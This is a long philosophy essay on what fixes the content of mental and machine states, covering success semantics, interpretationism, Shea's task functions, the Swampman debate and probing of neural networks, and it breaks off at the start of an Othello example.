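Suppose Nadia believes that the lake is frozen. If she wants to get to the far side, she walks across, and if she wants to fish, she brings an ice drill. Walking across would also work if the water were ankle-deep, so her wish to cross doesn't distinguish "frozen" from "frozen or very shallow". But the drill is useful only if there is ice, so considering every desire the belief could serve narrows down its content. On this account, the content is the least demanding condition that guarantees success, which rules out "frozen on a Tuesday" even though that would guarantee success too.

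The objection that people often succeed by luck isn't a problem for the theory, because the formula defines content by what would guarantee success, not by what happened to accompany it. If Nadia wrongly believes that the library is open, sets out to return a book and meets the librarian on the way, she succeeds by luck although her belief is false.

Systematic luck is harder to deal with. Suppose a sailor believes that the harbour is 10 nautical miles away and that her boat does 5 knots. In fact the distance is 12 miles and the boat does 6 knots. She allows two hours for the trip and always arrives on time, so two false beliefs lead to success on every trip. A defender of the theory can reply that trips she could make also count, even if she never makes them. If she borrowed a boat that she correctly believed did 4 knots, she would allow two and a half hours but need three, because her belief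 about the distance is false.

This reply makes content depend on possible actions. It also assumes that her belief about the borrowed boat is true, and we could test that belief only by assuming that others are true. Success semantics therefore has to assign contents to all of a person's beliefs together.

Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that even true beliefs do not guarantee success, because people don't know about everything that could get in their way. Nadia may be right that the lake is frozen, but a fence may still stop her halfway. Adding "and there is no fence" to the content of her belief would be absurd, since she has never thought about fences and the list of possible obstacles has no end. Bence Nanay has revised the theory to defend it from objections, as have Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel, but in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018), González de Prado Salas considers its problems unsolved.

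*Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) discusses a difficulty about beliefs held without full confidence. Ida thinks there is an even chance that p. She accepts a free bet that pays $500 if p is false, so her partial belief that p leads to an action that succeeds if p is false. A defender of success semantics could say that the content of her belief depends on what she would do if she were certain of it. But the defender must then explain, without mentioning p, what makes that certainty a stronger version of the same belief and not a different belief.

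### Where desires get their content

Success semantics explains the content of beliefs by the satisfaction of desires, so it also has to explain what desires are for. The natural answer, that a desire is for whatever it would bring about if the beliefs it combined with were true, is circular because it presupposes the content of those beliefs.

Whyte tried to break this circle by starting with a few basic desires. Chandler, in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, argues that the strategy fails, and divides it into three steps:

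1. Find what makes a basic desire go away and also reinforces the behaviour that led to it. This is what the desire is for.
2. Use the basic desires to work out the truth conditions of some beliefs.
3. Use those beliefs to work out what the remaining desires are for.

The first step runs into difficulty. Suppose a rat's craving for sugar goes away when it licks saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy, and the rat learns to press the lever that delivers it. By Whyte's test, the craving was for saccharin as much as for sugar. The test can also miss cases where a desire is satisfied, because people sometimes get what they want without noticing, and this reinforces nothing.

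Whyte's remedy was to ask what would still satisfy and reinforce the desire no matter how much the creature's perception improved. A rat with sharper senses might reject saccharin, but it might also come to reject all but the purest sugar, and we would then say that its tastes had changed. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that deciding what counts as an improvement requires assumptions about what the creature wants, which makes the explanation circular again.

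A different remedy is to say that the most basic desires are for sensations. The rat wants a sweet taste, and saccharin provides one, so there is no mismatch to explain. The theory can then build up to beliefs about the world and desires for things in it. The drawback is that the first contents concern the creature's own states. A low-battery signal in the docking robot would at first be a desire for a higher reading on its voltage sensor, not for a charger. The fuel gauge raised the same problem, since it seemed to be about a nearby cause, the current in its wire.

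### Content as what the best interpretation assigns

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that an agent's beliefs and desires have the contents that a fully informed interpreter would assign to make the best overall sense of its behaviour. They don't ground content in basic desires.

Davidson imagines someone interpreting a stranger's language without a dictionary. She notes which sentences the stranger accepts in which circumstances, and assumes that the stranger is mostly right and fairly consistent. She couldn't begin without this assumption, known as the principle of charity, because someone whose beliefs could be wildly wrong might mean almost anything by any sentence. Dennett's interpreter wants to predict behaviour. She can often predict a chess program's move without knowing its code, by asking what the program ought to do if it wants to win and knows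 the position. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and holds that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs and desires.

Other theories treat good prediction as at most evidence of content, whereas interpretationists hold that there is no further fact that good prediction could mislead us about. It is as if being an acid were nothing more than reacting as acids do in every possible test. An interpreter can still be wrong, because she has seen only a sample of the behaviour, and someone who has watched ten moves may predict the eleventh badly. But an interpretation that fits everything the system does and would do can't be mistaken. So even for an interpretationist, a short test is evidence of a wider pattern of behaviour, though not of something hidden behind it.

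One might object that interpreters have thoughts too, so this explains content in terms of more content. Dennett answers in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. A chess program, for example, would protect its queen just as predictably if no one watched it play.

Davidson gives an example in which two interpretations fit equally well but assign different referents. Suppose everything has exactly one shadow. On the usual interpretation, "Wilt" refers to Wilt, and "is tall" is true of tall things. On the other, "Wilt" refers to Wilt's shadow, and "is tall" is true of the shadows of tall things. "Wilt is tall" is true in exactly the same circumstances on both, and we can reinterpret the rest of the language in the same way. Davidson concludes that nothing makes one interpretation the right one, any more than a temperature is really in Celsius and not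 Fahrenheit. On his view, we assign referents to words to work out when sentences are true, and any assignment that gets this right will do.

Dennett even allows that two interpretations of a person could differ in some of their predictions about what the person will do and still be equally accurate overall, with no deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

The docking robot shows how large this concession is. One interpreter says that the robot wants to reach lamps, and another says that it wants power and takes lamps as signs of chargers. Both correctly predict that it will drive to the lamp in the new room. If the trainers switch learning on, the second interpreter can also predict that the robot will gradually stop following a lamp that no longer leads to power, so more behaviour can help decide between the interpretations. But if learning stays off for good, and interpreters consider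 only what the robot would now do, nothing decides between them except perhaps charity, which favours the first because the robot then makes no mistakes. If charity does not decide either, there is no fact about how often the robot misrepresents the new room.

### Outcomes that a system is organised to achieve

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks what gives content to states simpler than beliefs and conscious states, such as those that guide a reaching hand. His answer combines a system's history with how it works now, and relies on neither desires nor interpreters.

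He begins with the squirrel and bird feeder that Yetman also uses. The squirrel crosses a thin branch in the wind, gets past a collar meant to keep it out and, if it falls, tries again from the ground. It is hard to watch this without thinking that the squirrel is after the nuts. Shea wants to capture that impression without assuming that the squirrel represents a goal, so he defines the kind of outcome involved:

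- An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different external conditions that bear on success.
- An outcome is stabilised if its past effects systematically explain why the system is now disposed to produce it. This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because the outcome helped to keep an individual organism alive.
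- An outcome is a task function of the system if it is robust and either stabilised or the result of intentional design.

Getting nuts can be a task function of a squirrel through all three kinds of history. Its ancestors left more offspring because they got food, it learned its route because the route led to nuts, and eating has kept it alive. Learning alone can also produce a task function. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its brain acquires one, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival or reproduction.

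Shea's robustness requirement excludes a ball that shakes itself until it reaches the bottom of a crater. The ball gets there from many starting points, but it shakes the same way whatever the circumstances. A plant that scatters its seeds in every direction can still qualify if it responds to several cues about when to release them, because Shea does not require varied movements.

Shea gives two reasons for counting only stabilisation that has already happened. First, many outcomes would help an organism in some circumstances, so counting possible benefits would give it far too many functions. Second, the nuts the squirrel got last week can explain why it climbs the pole today, but a future benefit can't.

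Luck doesn't create a task function. If a monkey's accidental twitch once shakes down some fruit, and nothing systematic explains why, getting fruit does not become a stabilised function of twitching. Success semantics deals with luck by considering other actions the agent might have performed, whereas Shea asks why the success occurred.

Intentional design could easily give machines task functions, but Shea, like the teleosemanticists, excludes it from his account of underived content. His definition also restricts persistence to organisms, although in one example he counts a robot's recharging because it keeps the robot running. Learning from feedback is therefore the clearest way for a machine to acquire task functions.

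### One outcome, several contents

A task function is something the whole system achieves. To explain what its internal states represent, Shea adds exploitable relations between those states and the world, meaning relations the system can use. The two kinds are correlation and map-like correspondence, such as that between cells in a rat's hippocampus and places around the rat.

A correlation is exploitable if one state raises or lowers the probability of another throughout some region for a single reason. Shea imagines a shade of green that indicates harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, a natural poison in leaves. Someone who learns the correlation from meat and then refuses the leaves avoids illness only by accident, because the correlation she learned did not extend to leaves.

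Shea shows how the parts of the theory fit together with a toy robot that moves along a line to a charger. Here it is with invented numbers. The charger is at 80 cm. One internal register, r, normally equals the robot's distance in centimetres from the left end. Another, t, holds a target. The robot computes

δ = t − r

and moves right if δ is positive, left if it is negative, and not at all if it is zero. At first t changes at random between trips, so the robot stops in random places. One day t happens to be 80. The robot reaches the charger, and recharging fixes t at that value.

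The robot now gets to the charger from anywhere on the line. At 30 cm, δ is 50 and it moves right. At 95 cm, δ is −15 and it moves left. If someone pushes it from 60 cm back to 20 cm, r changes and the robot sets off again. Reaching the charger is robust, and learning has stabilised it, so it is a task function. The robot reaches the charger because r correlates with the robot's position, t with the charger's position, and δ with the distance between them, so on Shea's theory these are the contents of r, t and δ.

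If a fault makes r too high by 10, the robot stops when r reaches 80, at 70 cm, and gets no power. It fails because r misrepresents its position. If the motor burned out at 70 cm instead, r would be correct and the robot would still fail, so the theory doesn't treat every failure as misrepresentation.

If the bench gets warmer towards the charger, r also correlates with temperature. For Shea, a state's content comes from the correlation that explains, without the help of another correlation, how the system achieves its task function. He calls this unmediated explanatory information. Temperature is relevant only because it correlates with position, so r represents position.

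### Does the combination weaken both parts?

In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez argues that the parts of Shea's theory do not support each other. Part of his criticism concerns robustness, which Shea needs in order to be more selective than standard teleosemantics about which systems represent. On a weak reading, almost anything that selection has preserved is robust, so the requirement excludes almost nothing. Shea even gives bacteria that swim away from harmful chemicals as an example of robustness.

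A stronger reading comes from Shea's example of a plant that closes its flowers at night. If the plant responds only to temperature, closing is an evolutionary function but not a robust outcome. If it also responds to light, it has two ways of detecting the evening, and closing becomes a simple task function. But Sánchez points out that anyone can count these ways without knowing the plant's history. If the plant's present organisation is enough to show that its behaviour needs a representational explanation, its history is unnecessary.

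According to Sánchez, Shea replies that robustness and stabilisation are distinct but tend to occur together because of laws of nature, and that robustness comes in degrees. Sánchez answers that a theory meant to separate systems that represent from those that don't needs more than a difference of degree.

The argument against the strong reading seems to fail. Someone can check that a person is unmarried without checking that he is a man, but a bachelor has to be both. Similarly, a biologist can establish that the plant has two channels without knowing its history, but that history may still be necessary to make closing at night a success and staying open a failure.

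The complaint that robustness is unclear is harder to answer. The toy robot has only one source of information about its position, yet Shea counts its behaviour as slightly robust because it starts from different places. The plant with one channel also copes with different temperatures, but it does not qualify as robust. Shea could say that the robot computes a different response for each position, whereas the plant only opens or closes, but his definition doesn't mention this difference. The docking robot, which turns in different directions but responds only to red light, falls between the toy robot and the plant.

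Sánchez also argues that if history and exploitable relations are both necessary for content, neither should be enough to determine what a state represents, yet in Shea's own examples one of them always is. People have a system in the parietal cortex whose activity correlates with how many items they have met, whether these are objects, flashes or tones. Shea concludes that it represents number in general. Sánchez objects that Shea can describe the participants' task as "reporting the number of items" only if he has already decided that the system represents number and not sometimes tones and sometimes objects. In that case, the correlation alone has determined the content. In other passages, natural selection is precise enough to determine what a frog's state represents without any help from correlation.

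The toy robot is a good reply to this. It has one task function, reaching the charger, but r, t and δ have three different contents. The theory needs the robot's history of recharging to establish which outcome counts as success, and therefore whether stopping at 70 cm is a failure. It also needs the correlations of the three states, because the history alone doesn't distinguish them. A teleosemanticist could instead give every component a function and a history of its own, as Neander does, so the robot doesn't show that Shea's combination is the only one that works.

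Sánchez also suspects Shea of borrowing contents from the scientists whose work he is supposed to explain. In one of Shea's case studies, monkeys got a reward for choosing by colour, and Shea says their brain states represent colour because the experiment was set up in terms of colours in the world. Sánchez objects that the scientists set it up in those terms. But the monkeys got their reward when their choice matched the colour, however anyone described the experiment. In a reply to other critics, Shea denies that cognitive scientists are the authority on which behaviours count as successes. He treats this as a question for theorists and answers it with task functions.

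### How little is enough for representation

The same worry about being too permissive led to a simpler combination. Souza Filho, in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, looks for the least that a sensory state needs in order to represent something. He proposes two conditions:

- The system uses the state as a stand-in for an external feature, and this produces behaviour that achieves a result the system is pursuing when the feature is present.
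- A constancy mechanism produces the state, so that it stays the same when the feature is present even though the stimulation reaching the senses varies.

On its own, the first condition, the success pattern, is too easy to meet. When human blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases antidiuretic hormone, which makes the kidneys retain water. The kidneys use the hormone as a stand-in for high concentration, and this usually restores the balance. Souza Filho thinks that calling the hormone a representation adds no explanation, because the same kind of stimulus always triggers its release. He says the same of single-celled paramecia that swim away from light.

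A vervet monkey gives its eagle alarm when it sees an eagle at different distances and angles and in different lighting. Describing each causal chain separately would miss the eagle they have in common. Saying that the monkey represents an eagle lets us explain these cases together and predict what it would do if the light or angle changed. Souza Filho argues that this extra explanatory power justifies talk of representation. He doesn't also require varied behaviour, because we can recognise that several actions have the same goal without supposing that any state represents anything.

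The hormone example is less simple than he suggests, because a fall in blood volume or pressure also triggers the hormone's release. By the standard Shea applies to the plant, two triggers might be enough for constancy. Souza Filho can reply that the triggers are two different conditions, not two appearances of one. But someone could also describe them as signs of a single condition, a need to retain water. Whether there is constancy therefore depends on what we take the external feature to be, but the constancy condition was supposed to help settle whether the state represents such a feature at all.

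His proposal also leaves open what makes a result the one the system is pursuing. Biological function is one answer, but he doesn't commit to it. Without some answer, we can't say whether the docking robot succeeds or fails in the new room.

### Can success supply a standard of correctness?

All of this assumes that success can explain what it is for a state to be correct, and useful false beliefs challenge that assumption. Sailors can navigate by the stars as if the sky were a sphere turning around the earth, and they reach port as reliably as they would with modern astronomy. If success sets the standard, it is unclear why the old picture isn't correct.

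Success semantics can handle this case because it counts possible actions. The belief does not guarantee success for every desire, since anyone who relied on the old picture to send a spacecraft to Mars would miss. Shea's theory counts only outcomes that have stabilised behaviour in the past. On that theory, an internal state that had only guided sailors would probably represent where stars appear in the sky, not what moves around what. The state would be correct, but its content would be more modest than that of the sailor's belief. This seems reasonable for the simple states Shea discusses, but it would be a poor account of astronomy, where people disagree about matters that have made no difference to what they have done.

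A further objection is that no amount of success can show that a state ought to be true. Shea accepts this and says he is not trying to explain a genuine "ought". His standard of correctness is descriptive, like the standard a heart's function sets for it. That is enough for deciding whether a machine's state misrepresents something. Philosophers who think that meaning involves obligations, such as an obligation to withdraw a claim one can't defend, need something more than success, perhaps a practice in which people give reasons and correct one another.

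### Which performance counts

The theories therefore count different things as performance, and some of what they count has not happened.

| Theory | Performance that helps to fix content | Past or present | Actual or possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success semantics | Actions that would satisfy the agent's desires | Present dispositions | Possible |
| Interpretationism | The whole pattern of behaviour that an interpreter has to make sense of | Not tied to one time | Both |
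| Shea's theory | Outcomes that stabilised the system's behaviour, if it produces them robustly | Past stabilisation, present organisation | Actual successes, but robustness includes what the system would do |
| Souza Filho's proposal | Achieving a pursued result by means of a state that stays constant | Present organisation | Both |

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test items on which a system's output matches an answer key. Success semantics needs actions that satisfy the system's own desires, if it has any, so a benchmark measures the wrong kind of success, because its answer key records what the examiners wanted. The items also cover only a few of the actions a belief might guide.

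An interpretationist would want to know which items the system got wrong and what it would have done with others. Two systems with the same score can make different mistakes, as in the game with coloured tiles, so they might need different interpretations. The full record of their answers is part of the pattern, but a percentage score omits most of that record.

On Shea's theory, as in teleosemantics, a test taken after learning has ended comes too late to help fix content, although it may show that the system is robust. If developers then train the system on the results, its successes in the test can become part of its history. Even then, those successes matter because of their effect on the system, which would have the same significance if nobody had calculated a score.

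A varied benchmark could provide evidence of the constancy that Souza Filho requires, for example by presenting the same object in different lighting. But a system could pass by memorising a separate answer for each picture, without any internal state that stays the same across them.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point about a popular claim that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. The evidence is that models with better benchmark scores tend to agree more closely on which inputs are similar. Landau and Keren object that this agreement, even if it grows, does not determine what any internal state represents. Models can organise their inputs in the same way while it remains undetermined whether a state represents dogs or the pattern of light that dogs reflect. They suggest identifying the states that help a model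 perform a particular task and finding out how later parts of the model use them.

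## Same performance, different history

If past success helps to fix what a state refers to, two systems could behave identically but differ in reference because they have different pasts. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, and their favourite example is Swampman, whom Donald Davidson introduced in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

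Davidson thought the replica differed from the original. It can't recognise anyone, because it has never met anyone, and he didn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds. Although he was an interpretationist, he also held that what people mean depends partly on what they have been in contact with. Critics of teleosemantics draw the opposite lesson. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder reports that he informally surveyed colleagues who want a naturalistic account of the mind, and that Swampman was their most important reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

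### The argument

Everyone in this debate grants that Davidson's own thoughts refer. The critics' argument is then:

1. Swampman performs exactly as Davidson would.
2. If two systems perform identically, their thoughts refer alike.
3. Swampman has no history of selection, whether by evolution or by learning.

Conclusion: thoughts can refer without a history of selection.

Premise 2 is too strong as it stands. Davidson can think about his wife, but Swampman has never met her. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. Someone on Earth and her double there would behave the same way, yet many philosophers agree that her word "water" refers to H2O and her double's to XYZ.

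But the critics' conclusion also follows from a weaker premise, that if one system's thoughts refer to something, so do the thoughts of any system that performs identically, though perhaps not to the same thing. Swampman may not be thinking about Davidson's wife, but if he steps over a log, it is natural to say that he has seen the log.

### Denying that identical performers refer alike

Millikan accepts that Swampman has no thoughts, so she rejects premise 2 even in its weaker form. She had described a similar accidental double in 1984, three years before Davidson. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she argues that nothing in Swampman's head has a function. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. No use of his brain therefore counts as incorrect, so he can't think anything true or false.

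Fred Dretske's example of a car supports her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a freak storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Tercel, but the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Dretske argues that nothing designed the gauge to do anything, so there is nothing it fails to do, even if our first reaction is to call it broken. If we should give up that reaction, perhaps we should give up our first reaction to Swampman too.

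Millikan's more ambitious argument is that performance cannot fix reference at all without history. Suppose Swampman's "wife" thoughts refer to whoever he is disposed to respond to with them. What he actually does is a poor guide, because he may mistake the wife's sister for her and never find out. He may also have a "molybdenum" thought that he never uses. So we have to count what he would do in other circumstances, and then say which ones. If the wife wore a perfect disguise, he wouldn't recognise her. If a woman in Australia who looks just like her moved to his town, he would respond to that woman in the same way. In a theme park with mechanical rabbits, he would have "rabbit" thoughts about machines.

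We want to exclude these cases because the conditions aren't normal. To work out which conditions are normal for Davidson, we could start from those in which he learned to recognise his wife. Swampman never learned to recognise anyone and has no ancestors, so Millikan concludes that nothing determines which conditions are normal for him.

This argument moves the burden of proof to her opponents, as she admits. They might count only circumstances close to Swampman's actual ones and accept that his reference is a little vague. But premise 2 looks less obvious given how much "performs identically" covers. Swampman and Davidson would both be fooled by the mechanical rabbits, so their shared dispositions don't explain why Davidson's "rabbit" thoughts are about animals only.

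The encyclopedia also discusses an objection about consciousness. If Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson, then it seems to him that he is seeing something red when he faces a ripe tomato, and that experience is already about something. Dretske replied that Swampman has no sensations either, which many people find even harder to accept. But unless a machine is conscious, the objection gives no reason to think that its states refer.

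### Setting the case aside

David Papineau can accept all of the premises. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), he compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H2O. People pick out water by its role as a clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemists discovered that H2O fills that role. People likewise pick out beliefs by their role in thought and action, and teleosemanticists claim that states with a history of selection fill it. A thirsty traveller on an alien planet would gladly drink XYZ, but that gives chemists no reason to revise their account of water. In the same way, Papineau argues, a merely possible Swampman doesn't count against a theory about what beliefs actually are.

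Papineau used to say that the theory should override our intuitions about Swampman. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, then asked him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people for meat, given that they would have no plans or other thoughts. Papineau agreed that it would be wrong. He can say so under his newer reply, because our moral concern can depend on the role rather than the history behind it. He can also allow that Swampman would have beliefs, if "belief" means whatever fills the role in the situation we are imagining.

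This makes teleosemantics a more modest theory. If a possible Swampman could have beliefs, a history of selection underlies reference in our world, but reference doesn't require one in every possible world. The reply also depends on Swampman being imaginary, since Papineau accepts that the theory would be false if there were plenty of actual swamp people. Machines with unusual histories are much easier to make than people with unusual histories, so teleosemanticists cannot set aside the machine cases as easily.

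### How soon could Swampman acquire a history?

In a further reply, *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) accepts premise 3 only for the moment when Swampman appears. He imagines that his own replica materialises with one hand about to wave away a fly. At that instant its states are about nothing. But if there is a fly, the replica's eyes follow it and its hand keeps waving, whereas without a fly the hand would stop. Lalor claims that by then the states controlling the hand are about the fly.

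To argue that this contact matters, Lalor imagines that someone moves Swampman to a different planet at every instant. Each planet has insects that look just like flies but belong to another species. Swampman never completes an act of perception, so he isn't tied to any of these places, and Lalor concludes that Swampman's states refer to none of the insects.

Millikan and Neander would not accept this quick remedy. As Lalor reports their view, Swampman has no evolutionary past to give his brain the function of learning, so he cannot even begin to learn and only does something that looks like it.

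One wave at a fly seems too little history. Swampman's hand follows the fly, but success has not yet preserved or strengthened the state that controls the hand. After a few weeks in which success has strengthened some of his connections and failure has weakened others, he would have the kind of history that many teleosemanticists count as relevant. The critics would still object that he could refer on the first day. The appeal to later learning also fails for a machine whose learning is permanently switched off.

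### Two senses of "optimised"

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, describes the choice between these positions more generally. He takes the core claim of teleosemantics to be that "the meaning of something is what it has been optimized to reflect", and he distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as evolution, learning or a person's work, shaped it for a purpose. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by supposing that it serves a purpose, whatever its past, much as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that she wants to win.

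Anyone who requires historical optimisation has to deny premise 2, at least for Swampman's first moments. Demski could accept this, since Swampman's appearance would be a miracle. He also suggests that Swampman's brain would soon start optimising his thoughts as he looked around. Anyone who requires only structural optimisation can accept the critics' whole argument. But they must also accept that some accidents have meaning, including the pattern "1+1=2" that atoms of gas will form for an instant somewhere in the universe.

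James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objects that a theory without history is no longer teleosemantics. He would also avoid attributing meaning to the gas by requiring a producer and a consumer, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. But he concedes that without a history, several mechanisms might count equally well as the consumer, and the state's content might depend on which one we choose.

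Demski sees the choice as more or less free. If so, the dispute about Swampman may be only about how to use the word "refer". Millikan thinks more is at stake, because history explains why studying some humans tells psychologists about others. If most people they test salivate at the sight of food, they can expect the next person to do so too, because common descent makes people alike. Nothing makes swamp creatures in general alike, so psychologists can make predictions about Swampman only through his match with Davidson. This gives a science of thinkers good reason to take an interest in history, but it doesn't show that Swampman's thoughts fail to refer. A psychologist who knew about the match could predict everything Swampman did.

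### Three identical files

An invented example shows how this argument applies to artificial systems. A recycling plant trains a small network to open a flap when glass passes a camera. The network learns as the docking robot did, except that its connections strengthen when glass lands in the right bin. One internal state, G, comes to open the flap. On Millikan's account, G represents glass, and on Neander's, perhaps a certain kind of glint. A file stores the network's 100 weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Suppose three more files contain exactly the same numbers.

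**A match by chance.** A faulty chip fills a file with random numbers that happen to match. If each of the 100 weights can take 16 values, there are 16¹⁰⁰ possible files, or about 10¹²⁰, so nobody will ever see this happen. When the file first runs, G opens the flap for glass, but the file has no relevant history because nothing has kept or strengthened G for doing so.

It matters that nobody searched for the match, because an engineer who generated random files, tested them and kept one that worked would be selecting it. The plant could also start a selection history by continuing to use the chance file because glass lands in the right bin. This selection would be strange, since it would keep 100 weights at once without having adjusted any of them. Lalor considers the same oddity in a population of swampmen who breed successfully, and argues that selecting a whole creature at the first attempt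 is unusual but genuine selection. That seems right for G, because the flap wouldn't have opened without it. A state that made no difference to the flap would gain no function.

An engineer sends a copy of the trained file to a second plant. The copy has these numbers because the original had them, and the original had them because they had put glass in the right bin. If training had gone differently, the copy would be different too. It therefore inherits the original's history, and its G state can represent glass before it has sorted any bottles. Philosophers who tell the Swampman story rule this out by stipulating that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson.

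Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure, which has no location and no beginning, from the physical things that implement it. The chance file and the copy implement the same structure. If only the copy's G state refers to glass, reference doesn't belong to the structure alone. Comparing the two files couldn't reveal the difference, so an engineer would have to find out where each file came from.

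An engineer who understands optics could work out 100 weights by hand and arrive at the same numbers. An exact match is unlikely, but people do write small networks by hand, so teleosemanticists can't set such networks aside as merely possible. No learning process shaped these weights, but they aren't an accident. Papineau says that a silicon brain implant would have a selectional history "of a sort", because a technician's beliefs and desires produced it, and those have histories of their own. The hand-written network has the same indirect kind of history, so its G state has derived content, as a fuel gauge does.

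This difference can affect what G refers to. Suppose the engineer was trying to detect ice but got the optics wrong. Her G state would then seem to be a bad detector of ice, while the same state in the trained network is a good detector of glass.

Demski doubts that the distinction between original and derived content matters. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights automatically, optimises a language model. People optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. On this view, the hand-written network simply has a different history from the trained one. In practice, many machines would have both kinds of history, because engineers often try several designs and keep the one that works.

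### The octopus

Swampman has no history, but the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), imagine a highly intelligent octopus that has plenty of history, though perhaps the wrong kind. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

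Bender and Koller claim that the octopus could keep up small talk but would eventually fail. In their example, the islander at the other end describes a catapult for coconuts and asks the other islander to build one and report how well it works. The octopus can only send something vague and encouraging. Later she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks. The octopus can't help, they argue, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

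This is a prediction about performance, and it has not held up for language models, which now give sensible advice about bears and catapults. These models were trained on vastly more text than two islanders could send, and usually in other ways too, so this doesn't refute the claim about the octopus itself. But their success makes it risky to rest an argument about reference on the expectation that a system will fail.

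Bender and Koller also have an argument that doesn't depend on failures in performance. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a learner with access only to the expressions cannot learn this relation.

In a stronger version of the story, the octopus stops learning before it cuts the cable, and every telegram it sends is as good as the islander's would have been. A teleosemanticist could argue that its internal "coconut" state is about signals, not coconuts, because learning kept that state for helping the octopus predict signals. Another teleosemanticist could reply that the signals depended on real coconuts, so the predictions may have succeeded because the state matched coconuts. The word "coconut" in the telegrams is a separate matter, since English speakers had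 already fixed what it refers to.

This octopus matches the islander only over the cable. If someone put a coconut and a mango in front of it, it wouldn't know which was which. A defender of premise 2 can therefore deny that it refers to coconuts, since its performance isn't identical to the islander's. If we add that it would pick out the coconut at first sight, it becomes much more like Swampman, and many people would then say that it does know what a coconut is. The octopus is a better objection to the narrower claim that a system refers as speakers do if it matches them in conversation.

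### What follows from separating history and performance

Four versions of the glass-sorting network cover every combination:

| | Sorts glass well | Sorts glass badly |
|---|---|---|
| Training selected its weights for sorting glass | Trained network | Trained network with a smeared camera lens |
| No such selection | Network whose weights match by chance | Network with other random weights |

Each of these networks is possible, so neither good performance nor a history of selection entails the other. The docking robot's failures in its new room also showed that a system with such a history can perform badly.

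To draw a conclusion about reference from the table, we need a theory of what fixes it. If a history of selection fixes reference, G refers in both networks in the top row and in neither below, so good performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If present performance fixes reference, G refers in both networks on the left and in neither on the right. The two theories disagree about the chance match and the smeared lens. The table can't settle the disagreement over the chance match, because anyone who accepts premise 2 will take that network as proof that reference needs no history. The smeared lens is a harder case for the present-performance theory, which implies that dirt on the lens stops G from referring to glass. The dirt seems only to make G wrong more often. Defenders of the theory can avoid this implication by counting what the network would do with a clean lens.

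Performance can still be good evidence of history. Suppose 90% of trained networks pass a sorting test, compared with one in a million networks with random weights. Passing then multiplies the odds that a network is trained rather than random by 900,000. But if 90% of hand-written networks also pass, passing is no evidence of whether a network is trained or hand-written. How strongly a good score supports a particular history therefore depends on which alternatives are realistic, and chance is almost never one of them. To distinguish the realistic ones, we need tests in which different histories would lead to different results, such as showing the octopus a coconut and a mango.

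## What experiments on internal states can establish

Showing the octopus a coconut and a mango would test its behavior. Researchers can also examine the internal states of an artificial network, because they can read and change every number in it. They can use a probe to find out what a state correlates with, or intervene by changing the state and observing what happens to the output.

### Reading a state with a probe

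As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A researcher can record one layer's activations for many inputs and label each input with some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She then trains a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations alone, and tests it on new inputs. If the probe does well, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned information relevant to the property, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains. A linear probe only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds them up, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

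Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects this with mutual information. If H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, h the activations and L the probe's average loss in bits, then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about grammatical number. A high loss is much weaker evidence that the activations lack this information, because a different probe might have done better.

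Some early studies looked inside language models for the structure of familiar domains. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) mention two in *Emergent World Representations*. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found a geometric match between activations in BERT, a 2018 language model, and a standard three-dimensional map of colours. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick reported that language models, given suitable prompts, could map words for colours and directions onto a simple world. Such a match does not determine reference. If a model's states for north, east, south and west are arranged like a compass, relabelling each one as the next direction clockwise preserves that arrangement.

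### A model that has only read lists of moves

Li and colleagues wanted a "world" they knew completely, so they chose the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

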